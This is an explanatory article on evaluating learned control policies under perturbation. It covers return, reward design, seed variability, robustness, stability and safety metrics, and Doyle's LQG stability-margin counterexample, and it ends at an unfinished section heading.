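# Evaluating learned control policies with several metrics under perturbation

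## Policies, returns and perturbations

A control policy is a rule that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Such policies drive simulated walkers, robot arms and wheeled vehicles. Researchers usually judge a policy only by the average total reward it collects in a simulator much like the one used for training. Two policies with the same average can behave very differently once a sensor drifts or a motor wears, so an evaluator who must approve one of them for a real machine needs further measurements, including some taken under deliberately worsened conditions.

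### The cart and the pole

We can introduce the vocabulary with a small task from Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. In *Cart Pole*, a hinge without a motor joins a pole to a cart that slides along a frictionless track. The only way to keep the pole up is to push the cart.

The state is the full description of the system at one instant. Here it consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The observation is what the policy receives. In the standard task the observation is the same as the state, but on a physical cart the sensors would measure the state only approximately. The action is a push of fixed force to the left or to the right. After each action the simulator computes the next state and gives a reward of +1. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. Gymnasium draws each of the four starting values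 at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and ends the episode when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or at the 500-step limit.

A controller could play back a fixed list of pushes regardless of what the pole did. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) call this open-loop control in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*. A policy that responds to observations forms a closed loop with the system, because the angle determines the push and the push changes the angle that determines the next push. If one reading is off by a degree and causes a wrong push, the cart ends up somewhere slightly different and every later reading changes too. Whether the error then shrinks or grows depends on the policy and the cart together, so checking the network's output for one observation at a time will not reveal it.

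The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. If the pole falls after 200 steps the return is 200, and the maximum is 500. Many definitions give later rewards less weight through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $T$ is the number of steps in the episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything random: the starting state, the response of the system and, for policies that act partly by chance, the choice of action. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the plain sum. Evaluators can rarely compute this expectation exactly, so they run the policy for many episodes and take the mean, the average return.

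Discounting makes the return less sensitive to what happens late in an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is about 99.3 for a full 500-step episode and about 86.6 for one that ends after 200 steps, so losing three fifths of the episode lowers the score by only 13 per cent. Designers often build a discount into the training algorithm even though the task itself has none. In that case, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) advises measuring performance by the undiscounted return.

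The reward is also a design choice. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* has an optional scheme that gives a reward of 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the step that ends the episode. Without discounting, policies that drop the pole after 20 and 400 steps both score −1, whereas the standard scheme gives them 20 and 400. Neither scheme measures how far or how jerkily the cart moved.

### Algorithm, policy and learning curve

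Published results in reinforcement learning describe three different things that readers easily confuse: the training algorithm, the single policy a training run produces, and the progress of the run itself.

To distinguish an algorithm from the agents it produces, Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to one laboratory rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat. A claim about the subspecies requires testing many rats, and a claim about the algorithm likewise requires training many agents, each from a different seed, the random number that starts a training run. The seed affects the network's initial weights and, through the actions that the early policy happens to try, the data from which the network learns. Its influence can be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm, trust region policy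 optimization (TRPO), on a simulated running robot, with identical settings and different seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

After training, a policy's weights are fixed, so its results vary with each episode's starting state, the noise that occurs, and any randomness in the policy's own choices. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that play Atari video games, examined this variation for individual trained models and warned that careful treatment of training seeds does not guarantee a careful final evaluation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which compares policies for a low-cost robot arm, found on hardware that the same saved policy scored differently when tested again and that different training seeds produced different policies. For SmolVLA, one type of policy, the seeds differed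 mainly in whether the arm started moving at all.

A learning curve plots average return against the amount of training, so each point on it represents a different policy. Return does not rise steadily. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO) on seven standard tasks, with 30 seeds per task, and estimated the return of the successive policies from 500 fixed starting states. In about two thirds of the comparisons, using separate validation episodes to select a policy gave a better one than keeping the last. Stable Baselines3, a common software library, nevertheless keeps the last policy by default, so the policy at the peak of a learning curve may not be saved.

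Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure variability separately over time within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated episodes of a fixed policy. A deployed policy is one network with fixed weights, so repeated episodes are the direct evidence about it.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe a procedure for testing policies whose workings the vendors do not disclose. They trained one policy for each of four algorithms on each of three tasks, always from seed 0, then froze the weights and ran 10,000 episodes under every test condition. This gives ample evidence about those twelve networks, but it cannot establish that one algorithm is better than another, because a second seed might have reversed the order.

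Six training algorithms supply most of the policies in experiments of this kind.

| Algorithm | What marks it out |
|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | Clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one |
| TRPO (trust region policy optimization) | Limits the statistical distance between the policies before and after an update |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Adds to TRPO a penalty on safety violations, with a weight that training adjusts to hold violations near a set limit |
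| SAC (soft actor-critic) | Learns from stored experience and favours varied actions as well as high reward |
| TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) | Delays updates of the policy to curb overestimates of how good its actions are |
| Dreamer V3 | Learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on the model's predictions |

Two collections of simulated tasks also recur. The DeepMind Control Suite contains continuous control problems ranging from balancing a cart-pole to making a two-legged figure run. In Safety Gymnasium, robots move or reach goals under safety limits, and the simulator outputs a cost signal for violations alongside the reward.

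### Perturbations and their size

Nominal conditions are the test conditions with no perturbation added. For the cart-pole, this means exact sensor readings, pushes of exactly the intended force, and the cart, pole and track as the simulator normally defines them. GS and colleagues test with zero noise first and immediately reject a policy if it misses its task or safety requirements. Control engineers also use "nominal" to describe models. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) splits the description of a robot into a nominal part, which reflects prior knowledge, and an unknown part still to be learned.

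A perturbation is a deliberate change to the observations, actions, state or dynamics during a test. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) perturbed a cart-pole by tapping the top of the pole, adding an error to the force on the cart, and altering the four observed values. Making the pole heavier would change the dynamics. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) perturbed only the starting state, by as little as 0.0001 units.

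Perturbation size is the magnitude of the change in stated units. Glossop measured forces in newtons and observation errors in metres, radians and the corresponding rates, and used the standard deviation as the size of random noise. GS and colleagues instead scale noise to the range of each quantity, so that one figure covers sensors with different units. This scaling has drawbacks in the cart-pole task. Gymnasium's observed pole angle runs from about −24 to +24 degrees, so noise at 5 per cent of that range is 2.4 degrees, a fifth of the lean at which the episode ends. The two velocities have no upper bound, so 5 per cent of their range is undefined until someone chooses a limit.

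Evaluators who report the size of a perturbation also need to state what they applied it to. On a task in which a simulated robot must reach a goal, GS and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 2.9 per cent of nominal episodes, either by missing the goal or by exceeding the safety budget. With Gaussian noise at a tenth of the range applied only to the actions, the failure rate was 3.0 per cent. Adding the same relative noise to the observations raised it to 68 per cent.

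### Robustness, stability and safety

Robustness means that a policy keeps its performance when conditions change. Stability means that deviations die out. Safety means that the system stays within its constraints. In the literature, the uses of these terms overlap.

Vernade and colleagues give the standard definition of stability. Let $s^*$ be a target state, such as the pole upright and the cart at rest in the middle, and let $f$ give the next state. The target must be an equilibrium, $f(s^*, \pi(s^*)) = s^*$, so that a system that reaches it stays there. The equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start near it remain near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, so that deviations die out. A running robot has no resting state to return to, so the natural comparison is between two nearly identical runs, which either draw together or separate.

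Brunke and colleagues describe robust control as guaranteeing stability under disturbances up to a bound fixed in advance, so a control engineer may call a controller robust without mentioning reward. Young and Pugeault call a policy robust only if it behaves consistently and performs reliably under noise or attack. Brunke and colleagues include stability guarantees among the safety constraints, along with limits on the state and commands, while Glossop divides safety into robustness and constraint satisfaction. Chan and colleagues use "stability" to mean steady progress during training, which is unrelated to whether a controlled system such as a pole settles.

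Brunke and colleagues sort constraints by strength into those that hold at every step, those that hold with a stated probability, and those that the design only encourages. An evaluator has to know which kind applies, because "the cart never leaves its zone" is a different requirement from "the cart leaves its zone in fewer than one episode in a hundred."

The cart-pole can show each property without the other two. Suppose a person works beside the track, so the cart must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The task is to keep the pole up for 500 steps, and the perturbation is sensor noise on the pole's angle with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The policy can push the cart with any strength, because a cart that can only be pushed at full force never quite comes to rest.

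One policy is robust, since it keeps the pole up for all 500 steps with or without sensor noise. But it is neither safe nor stable, because it lets the cart move up to 2 units from the centre, and slightly different starting positions lead to quite different paths along the track. Another policy is stable, since it returns the cart and pole to the same resting position after any tiny nudge. That position is 1.5 units to the right of the centre, so the policy is not safe, and it is not robust because continuing sensor noise soon tips the pole too far for it to recover.

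A policy can also be safe but fail at its task. Suppose the cart stays within half a unit of the centre, but the pole rocks irregularly without settling and falls soon after the noise begins. The cart violates no safety limit, and the early fall even helps by leaving less time for violations. In the extreme case, an agent avoids violations by ending every episode immediately, which GS and colleagues call "safe but useless". To address this, they count an episode as a failure if it misses the goal or exceeds the safety budget.

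These properties also vary separately in real policies. Young and Pugeault trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on the DeepMind Control Suite's Cartpole Balance task, and all three performed well. Trajectories from slightly different starts converged under SAC and TD3, but under Dreamer V3 they separated and kept circling within a region of high reward. Dreamer V3 therefore had a positive maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. The rewards barely changed, so an evaluator who looked only at return would have missed the difference. In robot manipulation, *RoboPRO* (2026) treats a sharp loss of performance under modest changes of camera pose, lighting or wording as one failure mode and unsafe contact as another, and tests for both in the same cluttered scenes.

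An evaluator can follow roughly the same order as *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter that moves from estimating performance metrics to robustness, trade-offs and the search for failures. The evaluator first freezes the policy, writes down the requirements and measures performance under nominal conditions. The next step is to choose perturbations that the machine could plausibly meet, increase their size step by step and plot the results, then test whether small deviations grow. The evaluator then adds metrics for anything the return leaves out, runs enough episodes to distinguish real differences from chance, and decides whether to approve the policy, restrict its use or reject it.

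## How policies with the same return can differ

An episode of 1,000 steps on a robot with twenty sensors produces 20,000 readings, and the return reduces them to one number. Many different recordings must therefore share the same return. Let $n_\pi(s,a)$ be the average number of steps per episode that the policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Without discounting, the average return is

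$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} n_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

with an integral in place of the sum when states and actions are continuous. This is one equation with as many unknowns as there are pairs of states and actions. A policy can spend more time in one state and less in another without changing $J$, as long as the gains and losses in reward cancel.

The counts also omit how violations are spread across episodes. An average of one step per episode beyond a safety limit could mean that the machine exceeds the limit for one step in every episode, or for the whole of one episode in a thousand.

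### Summing over time

Suppose a cart should stay at position 0 on its track, and the reward at each step is $1 - x^2$, where $x$ is the cart's position. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. One policy keeps the cart at 0.1 throughout, so every step earns 0.99 and the return is 990. Another policy holds the cart at exactly 0 for 990 steps but lets it stray to 1.0 for the other ten, which earn nothing, so its return is also 990. If the real track has a wall at 0.5 that the simulator lacked, only the second policy will drive the cart into it.

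Any run in which the squared positions add up to 10 has a return of 990. The farthest point the cart reaches could be 0.1, or it could be 3.16 if the whole error falls in a single step. The return limits the cart's movement only very loosely. One step at 0.5 lowers the return by just 0.25, so an evaluator with only the return would need to see more than 999.75 before concluding that the cart had stayed clear of the wall. The largest value of $|x|$ from the same recording shows directly whether it did.

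Discounting breaks the tie, but it can favor the wrong policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy with a constant offset scores 99.0. A policy that strays for ten steps scores 90.4 if it does so at the start of the episode and almost exactly 100 if it does so at the very end, so a policy that crashes late would rank above one that never crashes.

### Averaging over episodes

A policy that earns 950 in every episode has the same average return as one that earns 1,000 in 95 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Whether the difference matters depends on what happens in the episodes that earn 0. A video game can be restarted, but a robot arm may have dropped its load and injured someone.

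*Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) uses a breakfast-cooking robot to show how policies with the same return can differ. One policy cooks a superb breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, about once a week. Another policy with the same average return cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day, and most owners would probably prefer it. The paper calls this consistency policy reproducibility and measures it by the spread of a fixed policy's returns over repeated episodes.

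The measure of spread is the MAD. The paper twice expands the abbreviation as "mean absolute deviation", but its formula is the median absolute deviation:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}\left(\left|R_i - \mathrm{median}(R)\right|\right)$$

where $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. Half of the episodes lie within this distance of the median return. To compare policies, Flageat and colleagues subtract the spread from the performance and call the result the lower confidence bound:

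$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the average return, $\sigma_\pi$ is the MAD, and $\alpha$ is a weight the user chooses. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is the average return. A larger $\alpha$ favours consistent policies.

In experiments presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, Flageat and colleagues trained two simulated robots to run, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They used four algorithms, SAC, TD3, evolution strategies (ES) and R-ES. ES tries many randomly altered copies of a policy's weights and moves towards the alterations that scored well. R-ES is a variant that also rewards a small spread of returns. The noise affected the actions, the starting state, the observations, the policy's weights or the reward, and had the same distribution in training and testing. The researchers trained ten seeds for each combination of algorithm,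 robot and noise, and ran each final policy for 256 episodes.

SAC led on average return in six of the ten combinations of robot and noise, and R-ES led in the other four. When spread was weighted heavily, R-ES led in nine. The weight needed to put R-ES ahead varied greatly, as three of the Ant results show. The last column gives the approximate weight at which R-ES overtakes SAC, calculated by dividing SAC's lead in average return by the amount its MAD exceeds that of R-ES.

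| Noise on the Ant | Average return, SAC | Average return, R-ES | MAD, SAC | MAD, R-ES | Weight at which R-ES overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 6,752 | 4,790 | 119 | 0.55 | about 17 |
| Starting state | 7,269 | 5,156 | 1.70 | 0.11 | about 1,300 |
| Observations | −184 | 4,644 | 56 | 0.15 | already ahead |

Flageat and colleagues used a weight of 2,000 for the Ant and 200 for HalfCheetah. With noise on the starting state, SAC's return was more than 7,000 and typically deviated by less than two points. Few users would give up 2,000 points of return to remove that deviation, so this reversal reflects the chosen weight more than any serious unreliability in SAC. The result under action noise is more persuasive. Consistency also has little value on its own. When the noise affected the policy's parameters, R-ES on the Ant failed the same way every time, with a MAD of 0.00 and an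 average return of 6.

A more serious weakness of the MAD is that it can miss rare failures. Of the policies that average 950, one fails in 5 per cent of episodes. Its median return is 1,000 and most episodes earn exactly that, so its MAD is 0. The policy that always earns 950 also has a MAD of 0, so the lower confidence bound is 950 for both at every weight. The paper recommends replacing the average with the median when episodes are few, but this would make matters worse, because the unreliable policy would then score 1,000. The MAD is designed to resist outliers, but these are often what a safety evaluator needs to detect. The standard deviation does separate the two policies, at 0 for the steady one and 218 for the other, and so does a count of failures.

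### Unrewarded variables and score ceilings

Policies with the same return can also behave differently at every step. Under the reward $1 - x^2$, a cart that jumps between +0.1 and −0.1 at each step earns the same return of 990 as a cart that rests at 0.1. The reward depends on the position but not on the velocity or the motor command, so the jumping does not lower the return, even though it would soon wear out a real gearbox.

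A maximum score has a similar effect. In the standard cart-pole task, a policy that keeps the pole within half a degree of upright earns 500 every time, and so does a policy that lets it swing 11 degrees each way, just inside the 12-degree limit. The returns of both policies therefore have zero spread, so a measure of spread like the MAD does not distinguish them either.

Success rates on physical robots have the same limitation. A success rate is an average return in which a successful run scores 1 and any other run scores 0, so all successes count alike. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a robot arm that had to push a bowl to a marked area of a table. In one successful run, the arm touched the bowl almost at once and finished in 4 seconds. In another, with the same policy, it waved back and forth above the bowl before touching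 it and took 15 seconds.

The same paper compares two policies with almost equal success rates. A two-armed robot had to pick up an energy bar and place it on a wooden tray. Both policies were trained by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to imitate recorded human demonstrations. The researchers prepared ten starting arrangements and ran each policy twice on each, using an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places. The person judging the runs did not know which policy was in control. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and policy B in 14, a difference far too small to call either one better.

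The two policies nevertheless moved and failed in quite different ways. Among the successful runs, policy B moved more smoothly, as measured by the number of peaks in the gripper's speed and by spectral arc length, a score calculated from the frequencies in the speed profile. Six of policy A's seven failures were in grasping, where it either missed the bar or dropped it too early. Policy B picked up the bar in all 20 runs, but in its six failures it then moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. The starting arrangements that caused trouble also differed between the two policies.

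Twenty runs are too few to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. But policy B grasped successfully in all 20 runs while policy A failed six times, and that difference is large enough to tell an engineer to work on policy A's grip and policy B's placing movement. The success criterion ignored collisions with other objects, so a run that knocked something over could still count as a success. Nkhumise (2026), in a doctoral thesis on robotic manipulation titled *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly argues that evaluators need to watch a learned policy at work because its cumulative reward may not represent the behaviour they wanted.

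### States that the test never reaches

In the cases so far, an evaluator who had logged positions, speeds and individual returns could have recovered the missing information without running the robot again. But if two policies take the same actions in every state the test visits and differ only in other states, their recordings are identical, and so is every metric calculated from them.

Two cart-pole policies can easily earn the same return but respond differently to a large disturbance. Each episode starts with the pole within 3 degrees of upright, and a good policy soon brings it closer, so the return does not depend on what the policy would do at 10 degrees. At that angle, one policy might push the cart the right way and another the wrong way, but the evaluator will not see the difference unless something knocks the pole that far.

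Kress-Gazit and colleagues saw an abrupt change of this kind in a robot that folded T-shirts. One policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. When the researchers repeated the same arrangements after the laboratory was reorganised, the policy failed in all eight runs, which the earlier success rate had not predicted. They suspected that something in the surroundings had changed but did not establish what.

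A policy can also be tested beyond its nominal run by making small changes to its weights. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses deterministic policies and simulators and starts every run from the same state, so repeating an episode always gives the same return. To get a distribution of returns for policies close to the original, the paper applies one further training update, measures the new return, restores the original weights and repeats the process with different training data.

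The experiment tested 600 policies on the Ant task, from 20 seeds each of PPO, TD3 and SAC, with 1,000 separate updates per policy. Policies with similar average returns after an update differed greatly in how much their returns varied. For some, up to about 10 per cent of the updates cut the return to less than half its usual value. Of two SAC policies with similar returns on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one hopped upright and steadily, while the other leaned into a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to end in a fall after a small update.

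Rahn and colleagues also paired successful and failing runs from the neighbourhood of the same policy to see how the failures happened. The two runs usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a sudden misstep. On a two-legged walking task, the misstep ended the episode. In HalfCheetah, where a misstep does not end the episode, the robot got stuck in a position that earned very little reward, though it sometimes recovered. Such a policy does not get gradually worse as its weights change, so an evaluator could not rely on a slightly lower return as a warning that it was close to failing.

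Later research has tried to train policies whose returns vary less after an update. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) modified PPO to predict the distribution of future returns and penalised predictions with heavy tails, meaning a high chance of extreme values. On the two-legged walking task, this cut the standard deviation of returns after an update from 799 to 196, and they report comparable returns. But on HalfCheetah, the same penalty raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413.

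The training algorithm also affects how well a policy tolerates changes to its weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far random changes could move a policy's weights before half of 64 altered copies no longer solved the task. Among policies that initially solved it, those trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO-trained policies did, depending on how the researchers defined failure. This fits a suggestion by Flageat and colleagues that evolution strategies favour tolerant policies because they test altered weights throughout training.

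None of these changes to the weights will occur on a deployed machine. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies able to withstand them may also cope better with unexpected conditions in deployment, but their experiments do not test this. An evaluator worried about a noisy sensor should test the policy with noise added to that sensor's readings.

Training does not settle how a policy behaves outside the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) give a general explanation for predictive models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Developers tend to treat these models as interchangeable, but the models may behave very differently once conditions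 change. An arbitrary factor, such as the random seed, determines which one the developer gets.

An epidemic is a simple example. In the early weeks, a model can fit the number of infections equally well with fast transmission and a short illness or with slower transmission and a longer illness, but the two versions then predict different peaks.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between training and deployment, where features that help a model in training harm it in deployment. When there is such a conflict, a developer has to give up some of the original score to get a model that works in deployment. With underspecification, a model that works in both settings may already be among those with equal scores, and the developer needs a further test to find it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which examine models under conditions chosen to reveal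 a particular weakness.

Their evidence comes from prediction, where a model's output does not change its next input. The same argument applies to control policies if average return replaces the held-out score. The closed loop probably makes the problem worse, since one different action can take the system into states where the policies disagree even more. Young and Pugeault's cart-pole policies, with similar rewards but different Lyapunov exponents, are consistent with this. This is a reason to test several seeds under perturbation before discarding an algorithm, because another policy with the same return may tolerate perturbation much better.

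### An optimal controller with almost no margin

These problems can affect even policies that are truly optimal. Control theorists have known this since 1978, when Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* showed that a well-known class of optimal controllers has no guaranteed stability margins.

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control assumes a linear system, Gaussian noise, and a cost that is a sum of squared deviations and squared commands. The controller uses a filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements and a feedback rule to turn the estimate into a command. Together they minimize the expected cost, which maximizes the average return if the reward is minus the cost.

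A gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the command can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. If a controller measures the whole state exactly and is optimal for a quadratic cost, the strength can fall to half its intended value or rise without limit, and the system stays stable. Doyle showed that this guarantee no longer holds when a filter has to estimate the state.

His counterexample has only two state variables:

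$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

A dot marks a rate of change, $u$ is the command and $y$ is the measurement. The noise $w$ disturbs the system with intensity $\sigma$, and $v$ disturbs the measurement with intensity 1. The cost at each instant is $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$, so a larger $q$ asks for tighter control. The optimal feedback and filter turn out to have the strengths

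$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

Now suppose the motor delivers $m$ times the command, while the filter still assumes $m = 1$. The stability of the closed loop depends on the roots of a polynomial whose constant term is $1 + (1 - m)\,d f$. If this term is negative, some deviation grows exponentially. Stability therefore requires

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{d f}$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $f$ and $d$ equal 10 and the limit is 1.01, so the optimal controller becomes unstable if the motor is slightly more than 1 per cent too strong. Since $f$ and $d$ are always greater than 4, no positive choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ gives a controller that remains stable when the motor is 6.25 per cent too strong. At $m = 1.02$, deviations take about 23 time units to grow by a factor of 2.7, so a short test might not reveal the instability.

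The controller is optimal for a cost calculated with $m$ exactly equal to 1, so its cost at $m = 1.01$ has no influence on the design. Increasing $q$ or $\sigma$ strengthens the feedback or the filter, which lowers the cost when the model is right but reduces the margin for model error. Doyle pointed out that many engineers had regarded these adjustments as ways to make a controller less sensitive.

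Some LQG controllers are robust. For the same system, a designer who models very strong noise at the motor alone can recover almost all of the margin that exact measurement would give. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter design for this purpose, and concluded that designers have to test each controller's margins individually. A neural network controller that uses noisy sensor readings has no better guarantee, and an engineer cannot usually calculate its margin from a formula.

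### Could everything go into the reward?

A defender of return could say that all these examples use the wrong reward or the wrong test conditions. If the reward included everything that mattered, and the average covered the conditions the machine would meet in use, a policy with a higher average return would be better and no second metric would be needed.

In the example of the cart with the wall, suppose the designer subtracts 100 for every step beyond 0.5. The straying policy's return falls from 990 to −10, which breaks the tie. But the designer has to know about the wall to add this penalty. The cart that jumps from side to side still ties with the resting one until the designer also penalizes movement, which means deciding how many units of position error one jump is worth. Completing the reward therefore still requires the designer to choose every metric in advance, and also to give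 them fixed weights relative to one another.

An evaluator who prefers the steady policy to the unreliable one, although both average 950, does not value outcomes in proportion to return. A different scale can express that preference. For example, if the value of an episode is the square root of its return, the steady policy scores 30.8 and the unreliable one averages 30.0. However, adding up the square roots of the individual rewards does not give the same value, so the reward has to arrive at the end of the episode and depend on everything earned before it, unlike ordinary rewards for individual steps.

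Some requirements are limits that better task performance cannot offset. For example, a designer might allow the cart to leave its zone in fewer than one episode in a hundred, and subtract 100 points for each episode in which it leaves. A policy that leaves the zone in 5 per cent of episodes would lose only 5 points on average. If it earns 6 points more on the task than a policy that never leaves, it has the higher return but fails the requirement. A larger penalty would reverse this result, but how large it must be depends on how much the available policies can gain by leaving the zone.

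Averaging over real conditions would lead an evaluator to reject Doyle's controller. If the motors in use vary evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 times their nominal strength, 45 per cent of them exceed the limit of 1.01. The long-run cost on those motors is infinite, so the average is infinite too. This works only if someone knows that motor strength varies, and roughly by how much. The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across machines. A failure rate of 5 per cent could mean that every robot fails once in twenty episodes, or that one robot in twenty fails every time. Replacing a few robots would solve the problem only in the second case.

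The reply is therefore correct only if the reward includes every consequence the evaluator cares about, on a scale where only the average matters. The test must also reproduce the conditions of use with their true frequencies and be long enough to keep the sampling error small. Two policies with equal averages are then equally acceptable by definition. A video game tournament decided by average score comes close to meeting these conditions, because the score is the actual goal and the test uses the same game as the tournament.

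Flageat and colleagues describe a weaker condition under which return can also be enough to rank policies. If random effects spread every policy's returns by the same amount, subtracting a multiple of that spread lowers all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Sensor noise that affects only the recorded reward meets this condition. Noise in the starting state generally does not, because policies differ in how well they recover from a bad start.

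Most evaluators of physical machines have only a reward designed for training and a simulator that relies on someone's guess about how often things go wrong. They can still write a fuller reward for the evaluation and apply it to existing recordings without retraining the policy, as long as the recordings contain the necessary variables. But the engineers with the energy bar could not have learned from even an ideal score that one policy needed a better grip and the other needed to find the tray.

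## Choosing what to perturb

Doyle's controller becomes unstable when its motor is slightly more than 1 per cent too strong, but an evaluator who tested it only with sensor noise would miss this. Because the system is linear, extra noise makes its movements larger but does not make it unstable. A robustness test reveals only the weaknesses that its perturbations trigger. The evaluator therefore has to decide where the perturbation enters the closed loop, how it varies over time, how large it may become, and whether to draw it at random or search for the most harmful one.

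### Where the change enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty simulated tasks and groups disturbances by whether they affect the observations, the actions or the environment. Environment disturbances can change the robot, for example by lengthening its torso, or its surroundings, for example by adding wind. The collection also includes false rewards, but these affect a policy only while it is learning.

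For a physical machine it helps to split the environment group and to treat delay separately.

| Entry point | Faults it imitates | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, miscalibrated or dirty sensor | The sensor's own unit |
| Action | Worn motor, sticking valve | Newtons, or per cent of the command |
| External force | Wind, a knock, a person leaning on the robot | Newtons |
| Physical parameters | Heavier load, worn tyres, longer pole | Kilograms, metres, friction coefficient |
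| Delay | Slow image processing, network lag | Milliseconds |

Observation and action perturbations are the easiest to apply because they need only a few lines of software between the policy and the machine, even on real hardware. Applying an external force requires something to push the machine, and changing mass or friction requires new parts or access to the simulator's settings.

One kind can sometimes stand in for another. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, point out that a heavier robot behaves as if an opponent were pushing against it. If the mass grows from $m$ to $m + \Delta m$, a horizontal force $F$ produces the acceleration $a$ that satisfies

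$$F - \Delta m\, a = m\, a$$

An extra mass $\Delta m$ acts on the original robot like a force of $\Delta m\, a$ opposing its acceleration $a$. This force is largest when the robot starts or stops and disappears when it moves steadily, so a constant push is a poor substitute for a heavier load.

Published results may not cover the fault an evaluator is worried about. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that most research on robust policies deals with false observations, although robot controllers are also vulnerable to altered actions.

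Delay should be tested separately because the error it causes depends on the motion. If a pole turns at 60 degrees per second, a reading that is 50 milliseconds old is off by 3 degrees, but if the pole is still, the same delay causes no error. Random noise cannot reproduce this, since a delayed reading always lags behind the movement.

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) includes an experiment that unintentionally resembles a delay test. It placed filters between the sensors and the policy to weaken hostile perturbations. On a simulated motorway, a SAC policy kept its full return under small perturbations chosen to harm it. Adding a filter that averaged the latest three observations cut the return to about 54 per cent of its nominal value. This average lags by one step, which may explain the loss, though *RoAd-RL* did not test this. Whatever the cause, an evaluator should test the policy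 with the filters the real machine will use.

### How the change varies over time

White noise takes a new, independent value at every step and is suitable for simulating electrical noise in a sensor. A constant offset simulates a miscalibrated instrument or a sloping floor, a brief pulse simulates a knock, and a periodic wave simulates vibration or gusts.

Two perturbations of the same size can differ greatly in effect. The random forces in white noise partly cancel, so their total push typically grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total push from a constant force grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 100 steps, a constant force of 1 newton has delivered ten times the typical push of white noise with a standard deviation of 1 newton. A policy corrects for some of this, but white noise is still usually the milder test.

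Independent Gaussian noise also rarely produces long runs of similar errors. Suppose a balancing policy fails only when the angle reading is more than one standard deviation too high ten times in a row. This noise would cause that in about one in 240,000 episodes of 500 steps, but a sensor that drifts as it warms up could cause it every time it starts cold.

Tessler and colleagues describe two patterns for actions. In one, an opponent takes over completely with probability $\alpha$ at each step, which resembles a sudden push. In the other, the opponent interferes all the time, and the machine carries out

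$$(1 - \alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

where $a$ is the policy's action and $\bar{a}$ the opponent's. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the opponent controls one step in ten on average in the first case and contributes a tenth of every command in the second. A policy might cope with one and not the other.

### Units and range

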